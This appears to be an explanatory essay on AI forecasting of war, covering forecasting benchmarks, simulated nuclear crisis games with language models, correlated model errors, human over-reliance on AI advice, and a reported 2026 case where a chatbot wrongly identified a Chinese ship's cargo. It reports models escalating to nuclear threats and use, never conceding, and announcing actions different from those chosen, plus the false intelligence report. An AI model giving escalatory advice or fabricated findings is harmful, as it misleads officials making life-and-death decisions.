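The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he concludes that they are now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his change of mind.

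These tests cover many subjects, and a system that is good on average may still be bad at forecasting war. The most striking success with war was a forecast about Iran by an AI system called Vico. On 19 February 2026 it gave an 89 percent chance that the United States would attack by 31 March, according to *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* (Bedő 2026). The attack came nine days later. On 21 February, Polymarket had put the chance at 63 percent for the same deadline. Under the squared-error rule, Vico's penalty was 0.012 and the market's was 0.137. But one attack is weak evidence of skill, because someone who predicted war with certainty every week would have had a penalty of zero here.

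*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested a Llama model on 210 monthly cases from seven countries that get little news coverage, including Burkina Faso, Myanmar and South Sudan. The model predicted escalation every time, so it missed none of the escalations, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. Questions in forecasting tournaments tend to be about events that many people follow, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can forecast a war that few journalists cover.

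### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Two studies in 2024 tested how language models, now several generations old, behaved in simulated conflicts. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, lead imaginary nations while another model described the consequences of their decisions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, but peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear attacks were rare. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

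*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

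In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or put their nuclear forces on alert. Actual attacks were less common. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
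| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above the use of a small nuclear weapon, so some games counted as tactical nuclear use may have involved only a threat. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases an accident made the model's choice more violent. But no model ever made a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices.

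GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 percent of the games that had one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of the others. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain all of the difference.

The other models often predicted GPT-5.2's moves from its past restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had habitually made threats without carrying them out. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had described GPT-5.2's past behavior accurately, but GPT-5.2 now had a reason to act differently. Human forecasters risk the same error when they predict a government's actions from its behavior in previous crises.

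*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest study so far. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the team varied which country was deciding and how the danger was described, producing 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, choosing from a list of actions shown in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

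Models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions about escalation. Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that allows it, but many people who use chatbots also get varying answers.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) found models less aggressive when it compared six of them with people in four simulations of real-world crises. The models made similar choices to the people in the early rounds and then diverged. The models mostly justified their choices by the need for stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned about how to defeat an adversary. In Payne's games, each model had to compete with a nuclear rival, and every game produced a winner. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the games as to the models.

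### Why a simulated choice is not a forecast

If a model chooses a nuclear threat in 23 percent of scenarios, that does not mean governments have a 23 percent chance of making one. The scenarios begin with a crisis, as human wargames do, so the result does not account for how likely that crisis is. The researchers also picked them to cover a range of dangers, not to match how often each arises.

The models' choices also depend on things that should not affect a government's decision. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. In their own study, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the situation was otherwise identical. This might reflect sound judgement about North Korea or merely its reputation in the models' training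 texts. The study's questions have no correct answers, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

Unlike real leaders, who could lose their lives, their families or their office, a model playing a leader loses nothing. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in the games remarkably high by historical standards. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses simulated agents to explore whether theories of conflict produce coherent behaviour in a controlled setting, and does not claim that the agents' behaviour carries over to states.

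Before simulations could serve as forecasts, researchers would have to show that models make the same choices governments made in past crises. This is hard to test fairly because the models' training data includes how those crises ended. A model that avoids war in a replay of the Cuban Missile Crisis may only be reproducing what Kennedy and Khrushchev did. Researchers could disguise the crisis or wait for a new one, but nuclear crises are rare.

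The simulations are more useful as evidence about the models than about war. An official who asks a language model to list the options in a crisis could have fewer to choose from if the model never suggests concessions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that language models could still influence the assessments those people receive.

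### When both sides consult similar models

Governments that use similar language models to forecast war may make the same mistakes, whereas separate human analysts would probably make different ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, averaging the three models reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for three independent forecasters of equal quality.

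Spiro concludes that the models act almost like a single forecaster, but the correlation between their errors exaggerates how many faults they share. Spiro measures an error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If two perfect forecasters give a war a 30 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, although neither made a mistake. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted with certainty.

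The models all overestimated the chance that the event in the question would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If newer models do the same with questions about war, two hostile governments could each receive an inflated estimate of the other's willingness to attack. In the earlier example of competing mobilisations, a first forecast ten points higher made war likely instead of unlikely.

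Forecasts can reduce the risk of war when both sides receive similar ones. If both governments learn that an invasion would probably fail, the attacker has less reason to begin it and the defender has less reason to panic. But agreement doesn't help if the forecast is wrong, as when Russian and Western analysts both expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

Widely available models also make forecasts harder to keep secret. A government can keep a report of its conditional forecasts from an adversary, but the adversary can ask the same model the same question and get a rough idea of what the report contains. The copy would be imperfect because the adversary would lack the government's classified information and models vary their answers.

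### Forecasts that feed other forecasts

AI forecasters take other forecasts as input. On ForecastBench, questions from prediction platforms come with the current market price or crowd forecast, which a system may use. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that leading models from 2024 had an average squared error of 0.122 with this number and 0.136 without it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that by August 2026, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price they were given. The superforecasters had not beaten it either.

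Copying a good market price can make an AI system's forecasts more accurate, but it also makes agreement between forecasts less informative and can make a forecast appear to gain support when nothing has changed. Suppose a published consensus puts the risk of war at 40 percent, and an influential AI system would put it at 60 percent from the evidence alone. The system averages the two numbers and publishes 50 percent. If the consensus then moves to match each new forecast, the system will next publish 55 percent, then 57.5 percent, and so on towards 60. A newspaper could report a rising risk of war every week even though nobody had learned anything new about the armies.

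There is little evidence so far that AI forecasts influence people's own forecasts. Spiro compared Metaculus users' forecasts on 179 questions before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what language models would later predict, but no more than one would expect from people learning more about the likely outcome. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus users are also unusually good at forecasting and were more accurate than the models Spiro tested, so they had little reason to copy the models.

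AI forecasts cost little to produce, so there are many of them, which creates problems. Suppose a system checks 1,000 districts every month, five of which will see an outbreak of fighting. If it predicts four of the five and wrongly warns about 2 percent of the rest, it will issue about 24 warnings, about 20 of them false. People can also run a model repeatedly until it gives the answer they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an adviser who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once. The adviser can then show it to a minister without mentioning the other answers.

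### How far people trust AI advice

Researchers can measure how much advice influences people by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and then asking again. Someone who first puts the risk of war at 20 percent, then changes the estimate to 40 after reading an AI forecast of 60 percent, has moved halfway to the forecast. Moving a long way can be reasonable, since the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, but it becomes a problem if people move just as far when the advice is bad.

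Several recent studies suggest that people are poor at judging whether a language model is right. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people using language models checked the results less and less, and sometimes relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had read only evidence that supported what they already thought.

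These experiments did not test generals or intelligence analysts reading forecasts of war. Those readers may be more careful because a mistake could kill people, but they may also have less time. A former senior military official told Defense One that the pace of deployment might explain why the Pentagon had not done more to monitor how AI tools affect their users.

Language models can also hide where a judgement came from. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on the subject with Air Force researchers, says the models' uniform style removes clues about the author. An experienced officer may know that one analyst is cautious and another always expects the worst. If both use the same model to write their reports, the officer can no longer tell whose judgement a report contains, or whether it is a person's at all.

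### The Chinese ship

An army may act quickly on a mistake by an AI system. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using intelligence related to its cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

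U.S. forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of AI-generated information. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the evidence behind the report and called off the operation. CNN revealed the episode in September, citing four anonymous sources, and Schuler (2026) summarizes it in detail in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Accounts differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the same command. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

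One of the sources in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) said that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The second claim is harder to assess than the first, because China might have answered a boarding with force or might have protested and demanded an apology. Either way, armed Americans would have been boarding a Chinese ship for no good reason during another war.

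The case shows that people with the power to use force can act on AI output before anyone has checked it. The report's standard format probably contributed, since officers saw a familiar kind of document and had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the main finding. The case provides no evidence about the effects of publishing a forecast, because the report described a ship's cargo rather than a future event, and it was secret, so neither China nor the public could react to it.

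Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, stresses that people supervised the system throughout. A person asked the question, a person circulated the answer and other people prepared the boarding. Human review stopped the operation only after the aircraft had taken off. The American military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the next mistake might get a closer check or none at all.

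A false statement about a ship's cargo is also easier to catch than a bad forecast. Officials could compare the report with the intelligence behind it and see that the two did not match. If the chatbot had instead given a 70 percent chance that China would attack an American ship within a month, officials could have questioned its reasoning, but no document would have proved the forecast wrong.

### Whether abundant forecasts will each matter less

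AI may make so many forecasts of war available that no single one has much influence. In September 1990, a newspaper reader saw one official-looking estimate of American casualties in a war with Iraq, while a reader in 2026 can ask several chatbots, look up a betting price and download a map from VIEWS. If the forecasts differ, the reader has less reason to act on any of them. Nechepurenko makes a similar argument about betting prices.

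This argument is strongest when forecasts are independent and come from little-known sources. If hundreds of systems use similar models and the same market prices, their forecasts will mostly agree, and people may take the agreement as confirmation. People also tend to focus on a few sources, however many there are, as they did with the reported Pentagon estimate in 1990 and a small group of analysts before the invasion of Ukraine.

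Readers also have good reason to trust some forecasts more than others. On Metaculus in summer 2026, a team combining all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the −0.26 of the ten best. People who want accurate forecasts will look for the few systems with good records, and those systems could become more influential as forecasts multiply. A forecast will also have more influence if a government adopts it, because an adversary has to consider what that government may do next.

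An abundance of AI forecasts could do harm even if it makes each one less influential. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says that AI fakes are making military and civilian leaders less confident in digital information. Bradley was talking about deception, but many false alarms from forecasts could have a similar effect. The intelligence failure over Iraq made some allies slower to believe American warnings about Ukraine, and a government that receives false alarms every week will find it even easier to ignore a correct warning.
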